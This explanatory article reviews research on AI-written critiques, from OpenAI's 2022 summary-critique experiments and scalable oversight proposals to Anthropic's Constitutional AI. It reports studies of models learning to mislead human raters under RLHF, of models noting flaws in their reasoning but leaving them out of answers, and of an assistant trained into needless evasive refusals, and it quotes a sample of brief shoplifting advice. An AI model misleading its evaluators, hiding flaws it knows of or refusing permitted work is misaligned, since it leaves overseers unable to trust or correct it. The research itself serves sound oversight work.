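# Model-Written Critiques: From Helping Human Evaluators to Improving a Model's Own Answers

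## What a critique model does, and the two uses of a critique

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that reads a question and an answer and explains in ordinary language what is wrong with the answer. OpenAI trained critics in 2022 to help the people who evaluate its models' output. The researchers also gave the critiques back to the model to see whether it could use them to write a better answer.

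*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The narrator of a short story describes a quiet king who does things himself instead of giving orders, and in the last line thanks him as "Minecraft Steve". The task is to summarize the story's setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom and adds a few remarks about the king and the narrator. The critique is one sentence: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The revision, a new answer written in light of the old one, places the kingdom in the video game Minecraft and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Someone who skimmed the story and missed its last two words would probably have accepted the first answer.

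The critic's task is Q, A → C, where Q is the question, A is the answer and C is the critique. Revision with a critique is Q, A, C → A. Saunders and colleagues also trained their models on a simpler task, Q, A → A, in which the model improves an answer without a critique. A model that revises its answer using a critique may do better simply because it had a second try.

### Training on human ratings

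The case for giving critiques to people starts from how companies train chat models. After its first training, a language model predicts likely continuations of text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still calls the dominant one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the model that produces the answers, known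 as the policy, so that it earned higher scores from the reward model on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

This recipe depends on the rankings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: R*, whether the output is really correct; R^human, what a person with limited time thinks of it; and R^train, the reward model's imitation of that person's judgment. Training raises R^train. If raters overlook a certain kind of flaw, the reward model learns to overlook it too, so the policy earns no extra reward for removing the flaw and may earn more by making flaws harder to see. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives two clear examples of what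 raters would struggle to find: every bug in a codebase and every factual error in a long essay. Occasional carelessness is a lesser worry because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, it averages out with enough data, while a blind spot that raters share does not.

In principle, training a model for human approval gives it an incentive to mislead, but how large this effect is in an ordinary RLHF pipeline remains uncertain. Wen and colleagues trained small models with RLHF on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then asked people to judge the outputs under a time limit. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With a general-purpose reward model, the share of wrong answers about the stories that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans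 via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the training run had cut the stories so short that the policy could not have worked out the answer for some 86–88% of the examples. The reward model never saw the stories. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and used no human raters, and they do not dispute that the incentive to mislead exists.

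### Help for the judge

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead emphasized the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term now also covers methods that let people correctly judge AI outputs on tasks too hard or too large to judge unaided. Most of these methods are still being researched, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using one in production.

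Two proposals from 2018 shaped the field, and in both, AI helps the human judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models argue against each other while a person decides which one said the most true and useful things. In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds better. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up what the other left out. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

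*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which uses an assistant instead of an opponent. People train a first model on a task they can evaluate, use it to help them evaluate a second model on a harder task, and repeat the process on still harder tasks. For instance, to train a model that writes fantasy novels, someone would have to read and grade whole novels. Assistants could summarise the plot, trace the characters' development and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the book, so people can train the assistants by ordinary means. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

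Using a critic is about the simplest form of either debate or recursive reward modelling. It amounts to a debate that stops after the first objection, or to recursive reward modelling with a single assistant.

### Checking a stated flaw

RLHF already assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Critiques need a further assumption, that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. One of the artificial tasks in Saunders and colleagues illustrates this. The model must set nine variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, and the critique names one condition that fails, such as "not g, or f, or a". The reader can confirm the flaw by seeing that the answer sets g to true and f and a to false, without checking the other conditions.

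Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them, offers an analogy. In place of the human judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as problems grow. H can solve problems in the class P on its own, and it can handle problems in the class NP if someone else supplies an answer for it to check. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Known algorithms can take exponential time to find such a route, but H can check a proposed route quickly. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that for some problems checking an answer is easier than finding one.

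A critic takes the judge one step further. The question becomes whether

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

is true: whether for the question q there is an answer x that H still accepts after hearing any critique y. With more rounds of objection and reply the formula gets longer, and when the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the problem, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge's share of the work can stay small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can decide, the number of queries the judge must make to the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

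The analogy is weakest at the "∀y", meaning "for every critique". One valid critique shows that an answer is flawed, but a critic's failure to find a flaw is very little evidence that the answer is correct unless the critic would have found a flaw if there were one. The theory assumes that it would. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

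There are also flaws that nobody can put into words. Saunders and colleagues note that most people can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog but would struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog. A model may likewise correctly classify an answer as flawed without being able to write a critique that a person could use. The difference between these two abilities is called the discriminator-critique gap. Saunders and colleagues suspect that such cases may be a core difficulty of aligning AI systems with human intentions, but their method does not address them. A milder version of the problem occurs in programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper on OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) warn that a complex bug may be spread over many lines of a program and be hard to locate or explain. They did not test such bugs.

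Other critiques are easy to state but no easier to check than the answer. Suppose a model proposes a policy on climate change and the critic objects that it would damage the economy. Checking that objection requires an economic forecast, which may itself depend on the effects of climate change. Saunders and colleagues give this example as a case where there may be no simpler task to hand to an assistant. A critique can also be true and still mislead. Alice's remark about the passport was true but incomplete, and a judge who stopped listening there would have ruled out Bali for no good reason. On matters of taste, raters who want different things may never agree that an answer is free of flaws.

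### A critique for a person and a critique for a model

A critique can be used to help a person judge an answer. It succeeds if the person's judgement is more accurate than it would have been without help. A critique can also be given to a model, often the one that wrote the answer, to help it write a new one. It then succeeds if the new answer is better than both the original and what the model would have written on a second try without a critique. McAleese and colleagues make this distinction in their survey of earlier work. They describe self-correction research as spending extra computation to improve the final response, and scalable oversight as aiming to improve a human judge's assessment without changing how capable the answering model is.

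People often conflate the two uses, partly because the first is supposed to lead to the second in the long run. Raters who catch more flaws give better ratings, and RLHF on better ratings should produce a better policy. McAleese and colleagues assume this step but did not test it, because a proper test would mean running RLHF twice, once with critiques for the raters and once without. They also note that it could fail if a critic removes some human biases but introduces consistent new ones.

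A critique can help a person evaluate an answer without leading the model to a better one. McAleese and colleagues show a task in which a user wants a Python function that opens a file only if it is in the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer tests whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique describes this test as insecure because a directory with a similar name would pass, and so would a symlink (an entry that points to a file somewhere else). It recommends the standard function os.path.commonpath or some more robust method. A rater can confirm the objection about names in a few seconds, because "/safedir_old" does begin with "/safedir", and will rightly mark the code as insecure. But if the model revises its answer only by swapping in os.path.commonpath, the code will reject the similar name and still be insecure, because that function compares paths as text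 and does not follow symlinks.

A critique can also help the model revise its answer without helping a rater judge it. If the model is told only that something may be wrong, it might rewrite the function and close both holes, but the same remark would not tell a rater what the holes are. There is evidence for this in OpenAI's 2022 experiment with critiques of summaries, where revision without a critique was competitive with revision with one, at least when the model could make several attempts and keep the best.

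Best-of-N is a standard technique in which a model produces N outputs, a scorer ranks them, and only the top one is kept. Saunders and colleagues use it to choose among critiques as well as among answers and revisions. The gain depends on the scorer. When a perfect scorer picks from two outputs, its choice is better than the first output half the time and identical to it the other half. If identical outputs count as half a win, the win rate is 75%. For N outputs the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2N), or about 94% for eight. Best-of-N is also a fair baseline for any critique method, because the computation used to write eight critiques and a revision could instead produce several new answers.

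Two further measures describe the critic itself. Precision is the share of its claims that are true, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. Suppose a program has four bugs. A critic that makes five claims, three of them true and each about a different bug, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. A critic that makes only one claim, a true one, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. A nitpick, a real flaw too small to matter, counts as a true claim, so a critic can have perfect precision and still waste people's time. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that make more claims catch more bugs but also report more bugs that do not exist, known as hallucinated problems.

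A hallucinated problem in a critique wastes a person's time and may lead them to reject a good answer, while a model revising an answer may try to fix something that was already right. A single accuracy figure after revision can hide these harmful changes, so it helps to report separately the fix rate, the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Nobody knows the best balance of precision and recall for training. McAleese and colleagues considered running a separate round of RLHF data collection for each setting of the critic, but judged it too expensive.

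## OpenAI's 2022 experiment with critiques of summaries

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested both uses of critiques on the same models. Contractors looked for flaws in summaries with or without model-written critiques, and the models used critiques to rewrite their own summaries. The critiques clearly helped contractors find more flaws, but their benefit to the models was less certain.

The models had to answer questions by summarizing one aspect of a text, such as the tension in a short story or the duties of a government office. OpenAI's contractors wrote over 6,000 such questions and summaries for more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Most of the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 1,500 words. The contractors usually included one question about a topic that the text did not cover, and the right answer to that question was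 a blank one.

### One model for every task

Each model learned six tasks. The last column gives the number of training examples that involved this kind of summary.

| Task | The model reads | The model writes | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | question | a summary | 6,235 |
| Detect a flawed answer | question, answer | yes or no | 31,279 |
| Critique | question, answer | a critique | 15,277 |
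| Judge a critique | question, answer, critique | yes or no | 41,724 |
| Revise with a critique | question, answer, critique | a new answer | half of 14,323 |
| Revise without a critique | question, answer | a new answer | half of 14,323 |

The contractors produced these examples in rounds. They first wrote summaries, which OpenAI used to train a model. The contractors then criticised that model's summaries and wrote improved versions. Once a later model could write critiques, they marked which of its critiques were valid and helpful. They were told to describe one specific problem in each critique, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. They also rated the severity of each critique, from minor to critical. A summary counted as flawless if the contractor had no criticism of it.

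Saunders and colleagues trained the models on all of these tasks with supervised learning, so the models learned to imitate the contractors. They did not use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT. For the two yes-or-no tasks, they used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as a score. The first task gives a flaw score for an answer, which the paper calls the "critiqueability score", and the second gives a helpfulness score for a critique.

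The critic could not approve an answer, because its input always began with a "yes" to the question of whether the answer had a flaw. One sample answer lists three ways to accompany Bach's motets. The model gave it a flaw score of only 0.18, but the critic still wrote that the answer should explain what "a cappella" means. A contractor marked this critique as unhelpful.

Training one model on every task also supported the argument for oversight, because a more capable answering model could make mistakes that the critic couldn't recognise. Saunders and colleagues argue that joint training removes this difference in capability, so they expect the critic to "know" about any mistake that the answering model knows about. But if the model doesn't recognise a mistake when it answers, it may well miss it when it criticises, too. The critic may also fail to write down a flaw that the model can detect,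 a problem the paper later measures.

OpenAI fine-tuned five models in the style of GPT-3. They differed in their earlier training as well as their size, so the paper ranks them by how well they predicted the contractors' text after fine-tuning. All five are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how well current models perform.

### Contractors with and without critiques

In the human study, contractors received a question and a summary and wrote down as many flaws in the summary as they could find, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Half worked unaided. The others also saw up to eight critiques by OpenAI's best model, sorted by helpfulness score. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

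The best model wrote one kind of summary, a contractor wrote a second in good faith, and the same contractor wrote a third that was misleading, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Contractors read each kind with and without critiques to help them, which made six conditions. Six different people worked on each question, one per condition. None of them had seen the text before, and they had no time limit. OpenAI chose texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, longer than those used in training, so that the critiques would have a larger effect.

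When the model had written the summary, contractors who were shown critiques found a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for those who weren't. The contractors shown critiques also gave lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Overall, they listed about 50% more flaws. Most of what they listed came directly from the critic, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, but they also found more major and critical errors.

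Finding the extra flaws took little extra time. In an earlier trial, contractors without help took 6.3 minutes and found 0.74 flaws per summary. With four critiques they took 5.8 minutes and found 1.06, and with eight they took 6.3 minutes and found 1.31.

### Why OpenAI planted flaws

Contractors who reported more flaws were not necessarily judging better. Someone who can accept any of eight ready-made objections by clicking a button may accept a few false ones, which also raises the count. There is no definitive list of correct objections to a summary, so OpenAI could not distinguish a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one using the counts alone.

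The misleading summaries solved this problem because their writers knew where the flaw was and wrote it down as the "intended" critique. They then checked whether other contractors had found it and judged whether the other critiques were valid.

Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the difference is about two and a half times its standard error. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when contractors had help and 73% when they didn't, so help had not made contractors noticeably more gullible. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. The number of invalid ones rose too, because contractors wrote more critiques and about the same share were valid. The number of valid critiques that the writer had not thought of rose only from 0.18 to 0.24, which is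 within the margin of error.

A sample from the released data shows how the critic could help. A misleading summary said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents criminal offences "by the judges and ministry staff", but the source text gave the ministry no jurisdiction over judges. The contractor who worked without the critic complained that the summary left out some duties but did not notice the false claim about judges. The critic objected to that claim, and the contractor who saw the objection copied it.

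In another sample, neither contractor noticed that the writer had removed a sentence saying the Isle of Man Treasury has almost 50 responsibilities, which made the few that remained look like the full list. Even with help, contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The ratings are less reliable evidence than the planted flaws. One misleading summary claimed that soldiers had come to take a girl's mother, when they had come for her father. A contractor who had critiques to help called this a critical error but still gave the summary 7 out of 7, the score for a perfect answer.

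OpenAI first tried to test whether critiques helped people judge which answer was better, which matters more for RLHF than listing flaws. Contractors chose the better answer in each comparison, and OpenAI treated the combined choice of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques written by people made a single contractor significantly more accurate, but critiques written by the model brought only a small improvement, within the noise. Contractors did become faster, but the comparisons needed much more labelling to show any effect, so the team dropped them. The 2022 work therefore gives strong evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but only weak evidence that they help people reach better verdicts.

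The main result may also have a less impressive explanation. The task was not hard and took people only about ten minutes. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, called the gain surprisingly strong and said it had made him more optimistic about recursive reward modelling. But he also suggested that the contractors may not have been very careful, or that a model that isn't very smart can still be good at noticing random flaws. If so, the critic mostly helped people find flaws they could have found themselves with more care. That is useful, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks that people cannot judge well even when they are careful.

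The experiment also gave little support to the assumption that checking a critique is easier than judging an answer. Contractors agreed with each other about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, and about as often when comparing two answers.

### Larger models as critics

As models improve, their mistakes may become harder to find, and a critic that doesn't improve at least as fast will become less useful. In this experiment, the stronger models' summaries were harder to criticise. The share in which contractors found nothing wrong rose from less than 15% for the weakest models to more than 30% for the strongest.

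The larger models were nevertheless better at criticising their own summaries, even when Saunders and colleagues counted only summaries in which a contractor had also found a flaw. As models grew, they improved faster at criticism than at writing answers that were hard to fault. Artificial tasks, in which a program checks every answer and critique, showed a similar but less consistent pattern. Saunders and colleagues saw "no strong reason" to regard this pattern as a fundamental trend, and did not know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning both to write answers and to criticise them.

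The best critic model's critiques were helpful more often than those of an InstructGPT-style model with no special training in criticism, but substantially less often than those written by contractors. OpenAI's later CriticGPT did better on code. McAleese and colleagues found that raters preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones in 63% of cases.

### Revising with and without a critique

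The same models then revised their own summaries. A model could keep its original answer if it had the better flaw score, so a good summary did not have to get worse. Saunders and colleagues compared revision using a critique with "direct" revision, which used none, and with writing eight new answers and keeping the one with the best flaw score.

Revision with a critique appeared to beat direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help further, though the results were noisy. Both kinds of revision clearly improved large models' summaries but did little or nothing for small models' summaries. When small models could not keep the original summary, they did exceptionally badly at revising with a critique.

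The advantage of critiques was doubtful once computation was taken into account. Writing eight critiques and then a revision takes roughly as much computation as writing eight new answers, and the two methods did about equally well. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the one with the best flaw score seemed to be the stronger baseline, and possibly beat revision with critiques. Much of the gain may therefore have come from choosing well among several attempts, which doesn't require a written critique.

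Some of the published samples suggest why a critique might add so little. One summary described the 1997 Singer Akai Cup, a cricket tournament, without naming the winner. The selected critique was that the summary should name the winner, and the model added that Sri Lanka had won. The direct revision, made without a critique, added the same sentence. The direct revision for the Minecraft story also mentioned that the setting was a video game, though awkwardly, at the end. OpenAI drew these samples only from cases where a contractor had ranked all the revisions above the original, so they do not show how often direct revision succeeds.

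### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can only help someone with flaws that it writes down. To find out how much it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities on a common scale. The model writes two answers to the same question, and the experimenters keep one of them:

- **Generator (G):** they take an answer at random.
- **Discriminator (D):** they keep the answer that the model's flaw score favours.
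- **Critique (C):** the model writes one critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and they keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

One way to measure the result is how often the chosen answer beats a single random answer from the same model. G scores 50% by definition, and the ceiling for a choice between two answers is 75%. The discriminator-critique gap is

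D − C.

For instance, if the flaw score led to a win rate of 62% and the critiques to 58%, the gap would be 4 percentage points. A positive gap means selecting by the model's own score finds the better answer more reliably than a person using the model's critiques does.

Both D and C beat G wherever the model could do the task at all, so the flaw score and the critiques were both informative. D beat C on summaries and on 3-SAT, a puzzle with true-or-false variables, while C beat D on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, which has multiple-choice questions about short texts. For addition, a critique consisted of the position of a wrong digit and the correct digit. For RACE, it consisted of a question that had been answered wrongly and the correct option.

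The measurement gives critiques an advantage over the model's flaw score. A critic can raise an objection it has little confidence in, and a person (or a program, in the artificial tasks) will discard the objection if it is false. The flaw score gets no such correction. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this advantage explains the negative gaps, where the model criticises better than it discriminates. They also consider it a real benefit of keeping a person involved.

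The positive gap for summaries is harder to interpret. OpenAI took it to mean that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". The paper also raises a more ordinary explanation. Some of the answers used in training came from contractors, and a model might recognise a contractor's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. Its flaw score would then be informative even though the model had not noticed any particular flaw for the critic to report.

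Showing people more critiques narrowed the difference. People chose better answers when they saw the best of eight critiques than when they saw a single random one, and better still when they saw all eight. Even then, their choices seemed to be worse than those made using the flaw score.

The results were more discouraging without a person involved. Given an honest summary and a misleading one, the model had to pick the honest one using only the helpfulness score of its best critique of each. Generating more critiques made this method more accurate, but it was never as accurate as using the plain flaw score, and its accuracy appeared to level off. This suggests that a simple two-step debate, in which an answer passes if its best critique is unhelpful, would have worked worse on this task than training directly on human judgements. Saunders and colleagues note that the helpfulness score may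 have favoured nitpicks because it did not measure severity, and that debate might do better on tasks where people share a consistent bias.

"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" argues that critiques could eventually reveal flaws that a discriminator would miss, though it calls this discussion highly speculative. Suppose nobody knows about a common kind of security hole. People cannot label code as having it, so a discriminator trained on their labels would not learn to detect it. A critic might still point it out, because a person could verify the hole after reading the explanation.

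The gap did not clearly close as models grew. It stayed about the same for summaries. It may have shrunk for most of the artificial tasks, but it seemed to grow for RACE. A constant gap is not very surprising, since both abilities can improve at the same rate. The gap closes only if criticism improves faster.

OpenAI nevertheless called reducing the gap an important priority. By December, Leike was less worried. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he described the gap as "surprisingly small" and reported that the team had since struggled to find a clean example of it in toy tasks or in a code dataset built for the purpose. He was still troubled that the gap did not shrink with model size.

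Recent benchmarks have found a related problem in reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they respond. The models sometimes note a flaw in that reasoning but don't mention it in the final response. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that take both images and text point out flaws in a user's input. On average, 46% of the input flaws that five models noted in their reasoning were missing from the final response. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63% for GLM-4.6V. *RPCBench* (2026) tests models on requests for recommendations that rest on a faulty premise. It reports that seven models left the problem out of the final answer in 27% of the cases where they had detected it in their reasoning.

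These figures don't measure the discriminator-critique gap, because they concern flaws in the user's input, whereas the 2022 experiment concerned flaws in an answer. The models' reasoning in these benchmarks had also already described the flaw, so the models were able to state it. The 2022 measurement cannot distinguish a model that is unable to explain a flaw from one that could explain it but doesn't.

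### Cost and reception

Saunders and colleagues thought the models were unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written, because the models only imitated contractors. This limits what the experiment can show about supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. The team also did not take the next step of training the answering model on the judgements of people who had seen critiques.

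The method also needed large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training. In *Bootstrapping models to critique chain-of-thought rationales for n-digit arithmetic problems*, Sherburn, Saunders and Gray tried to reduce the human work. They gave a model a few examples and had it write critiques of many incorrect calculations. They then kept the critiques that led to the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. On one-digit problems, this needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer human demonstrations. But the filter works only if the correct answer is already known, which it isn't for a summary.

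A former colleague of the team wrote on the Alignment Forum, an AI alignment discussion site, that the experiment was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting. He considered the results on planted flaws the cleanest evidence. He was less convinced by the revisions, because something other than good critiques could have explained their win rate of about 60% over the original summaries. He called the work a "promising sign of life" but didn't think it had yet shown convincingly that the approach would work in practice. He expected a much clearer success before long.

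## Constitutional AI, where critiques became training data

In December 2022, six months after OpenAI's experiment, Anthropic published a training method in which no person reads the critiques. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained a better model on the rewritten answers.

Anthropic had used RLHF to train an earlier assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but it often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, because the crowdworkers who rated its answers had rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without asking people to label answers as harmful.

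### One request through four rounds

The method starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. In one published sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model recommends going when the store is busy, taking small things such as candy, gum and batteries, and avoiding anything with a security tag.

The researchers then told the model to criticise this answer using one of 16 principles they had written for this stage, drawn at random each round. They called these principles a constitution. Each principle has an instruction for the critique and a matching one for the revision. For example, one asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal, and then to rewrite the answer without any such content.

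In its first critique, the model wrote that it had given practical advice on committing a crime and that petty theft can hurt store employees and poorer communities. It then revised its answer to advise strongly against stealing and suggest food banks or assistance programmes for someone who couldn't afford groceries.

In the second critique, the model called the answer "perfect", but it still changed a few words in the revision. In the third, it said the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did, and should discourage the user more firmly. The new version warned of harm to the user and others and ended with a plea not to commit a crime. In the fourth critique, the model said that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the request suggested that the user was a child. One of the 16 principles concerns young children, and it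 had probably been drawn at random for this critique. The last revision omitted the point about the law.

Only the first of these critiques identified a serious flaw. The fourth round removed something the third had required. This can easily happen when each round applies a different principle and the process has no rule for stopping once the answer is good enough.

To make a training example, the researchers paired the user's request with a revised answer, as if it had been the model's first reply. They left out the original answer and the critique. The critiques therefore affect the training data only through the revised answers, and this stage doesn't teach the new model to write critiques.

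Bai and colleagues did this with 182,831 harmful requests. People wrote 42,496 of these while trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a model wrote the rest. Four rounds for each request produced more than 730,000 revisions. To keep the new model useful, they added ordinary requests with answers from the helpful model. They then used this data to fine-tune a model that had learned only to predict text. The paper's overview describes training on only the final revisions, but its methods section describes training on those from every round.

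### Supervision without a reader

The method is nearly the same as in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, which Bai and colleagues call "very similar" to theirs, but they used the critiques differently. OpenAI's contractors could ignore a false objection, while Anthropic's method put it straight into the instructions for the next answer. OpenAI's models could also keep the original answer when a revision made it worse, which Anthropic's model couldn't do.

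Anthropic used instructions and a few worked examples to get its model to write critiques, whereas OpenAI trained its critic on human critiques. Bai and colleagues added the examples because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. The quality of a critique mattered only through its effect on the policy, so they did not need to check whether people agreed with it.

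Bai and colleagues presented the method as a way to "scale supervision", meaning to use AI to help people supervise AI with a smaller amount of higher-quality human input. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels. Even when a company publishes them, nobody can read them all and work out what they collectively teach a model, whereas anyone can read the 16 principles used in Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues said they wanted to make human supervision more efficient, transparent and targeted, but not to remove it entirely.

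This supervision differs from helping a rater notice a false sentence in a summary. People write the rules in advance, and the model interprets them in each case. If it misapplies a principle, no rater is there to notice. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and that needing less human feedback could lead developers to release systems that people had not observed closely enough. They also thought that such supervision would work for very capable systems only if the supervising model kept pace with the model it supervised and stayed aligned with human aims.

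The experiment still relied on human judgement. Anthropic had trained the original helpful model on people's ratings, and it kept using human comparisons for helpfulness. It eliminated human labels only for harmlessness.

### What four revisions achieved

Bai and colleagues scored the answers with reward models they had trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Some loss of helpfulness is to be expected when a model stops answering harmful requests, such as how to shoplift. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave later revisions higher scores, so on that measure the gain outweighed the loss.

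The steady rise probably overstates what the later rounds achieved. Reward models become less reliable at high scores, and the researchers urged caution about these results. When they read the answers themselves, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while later improvements were harder to see. Using more principles made no clear difference to the harmlessness scores. They kept all 16 because they thought more varied revisions would help in the next stage of training.

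Crowdworkers also compared the trained models in conversation, with instructions to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. They rated the model trained on revisions, without human labels of harm, as more harmless than the one Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, but less harmless than the one trained with those labels. They also rated it less helpful than both.

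### Were the critiques necessary?

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the critique from the effect of a second attempt. So Bai and colleagues also told the model to rewrite its answer without critiquing it first. They tested models of several sizes and scored all the revisions for harmlessness with the same reward model.

Small models' revisions were more harmless when the models wrote a critique first. For large models, the critique made no noticeable difference, according to the paper's main discussion. The graph's caption is slightly more favourable, describing revisions with critiques as always a little better. The paper's list of contributions includes the claim that critiques improve harmlessness but omits that the benefit largely disappears in large models.

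The content of the critiques also suggests that they aren't the main reason the revisions improved. In the samples from Anthropic's largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, the criticisms were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still usually less harmful than the original answers. Some of the overstatement may come from the instructions, several of which are worded as if the answer is harmful or call for the strongest argument that it is. OpenAI's critic had a similar bias.

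A likely explanation is that the instruction to remove anything dangerous or illegal is enough for a large model, which can recognise shoplifting advice as both without first writing a critique. A small model may need to write down what is wrong before it can fix it. If so, the critique serves as an intermediate reasoning step, and it is more useful when the flaw is less obvious to the model. Conspicuous harm in a reply to a provocative request is about the easiest flaw to spot. A false detail in a long summary is much harder, yet even there OpenAI had found no clear advantage in revising with a critique.

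The test has important gaps. It compared revisions but not the policies that training on them would produce, because Bai and colleagues used critiques for all their main results. It measured only harmlessness, so a critique might have helped the model preserve useful content without affecting the score. It also relied on a reward model rather than people.

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they thought that writing them might make the model's reasoning more transparent and might help with subtler harms. The idea about subtler harms is plausible, but they did not test it. Their own samples cast some doubt on the idea about transparency. In some, the model calls an answer perfect and then changes it, or makes an inaccurate complaint and then writes a good revision. In these cases, the critique is a poor guide to why the answer changed.

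The second stage of Constitutional AI uses comparisons between answers, not critiques. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and another model chooses the less harmful answer in each pair according to a written principle. These choices, mixed with human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model. Reinforcement learning against this reward model produces the final policy, which crowdworkers found more harmless than the models trained with human labels of harm.

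### Later versions of the method

Other researchers have kept the separate critique. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), that work showed that the extra synthetic data can cause a small model to collapse, meaning that training on machine-written text degrades its output. Small models gained the most from critiques in Anthropic's test, but a revision can be better than the original answer and still be poor training data.

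*Statutory AI* (2026) replaces general principles with articles of a penal code. It assigns relevant articles to each category of harmful request, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its answer. This gives the critic a more definite standard than "unethical", but the method has no articles to apply when a request fits none of the categories.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes the revision depend more on the critique. The critic reads a principle and lists the changes the answer needs. The reviser works from that list and a general reminder to refuse unsafe requests, but never sees the principle. An omission in the critique is therefore much more likely to carry over into the revised answer than in Anthropic's version, where the model could ignore a bad critique and follow the instruction to remove harmful content.

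Researchers can also train a model on written principles without any critique. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a teacher model receives a list of character traits and gives answers that fit them. The researchers then remove the list and train another model to prefer those answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) likewise shows a model a constitution while it answers. The researchers discard any answers or reasoning that conflict with the constitution, train on the rest, and later use reinforcement learning with rewards from another model acting as a judge.

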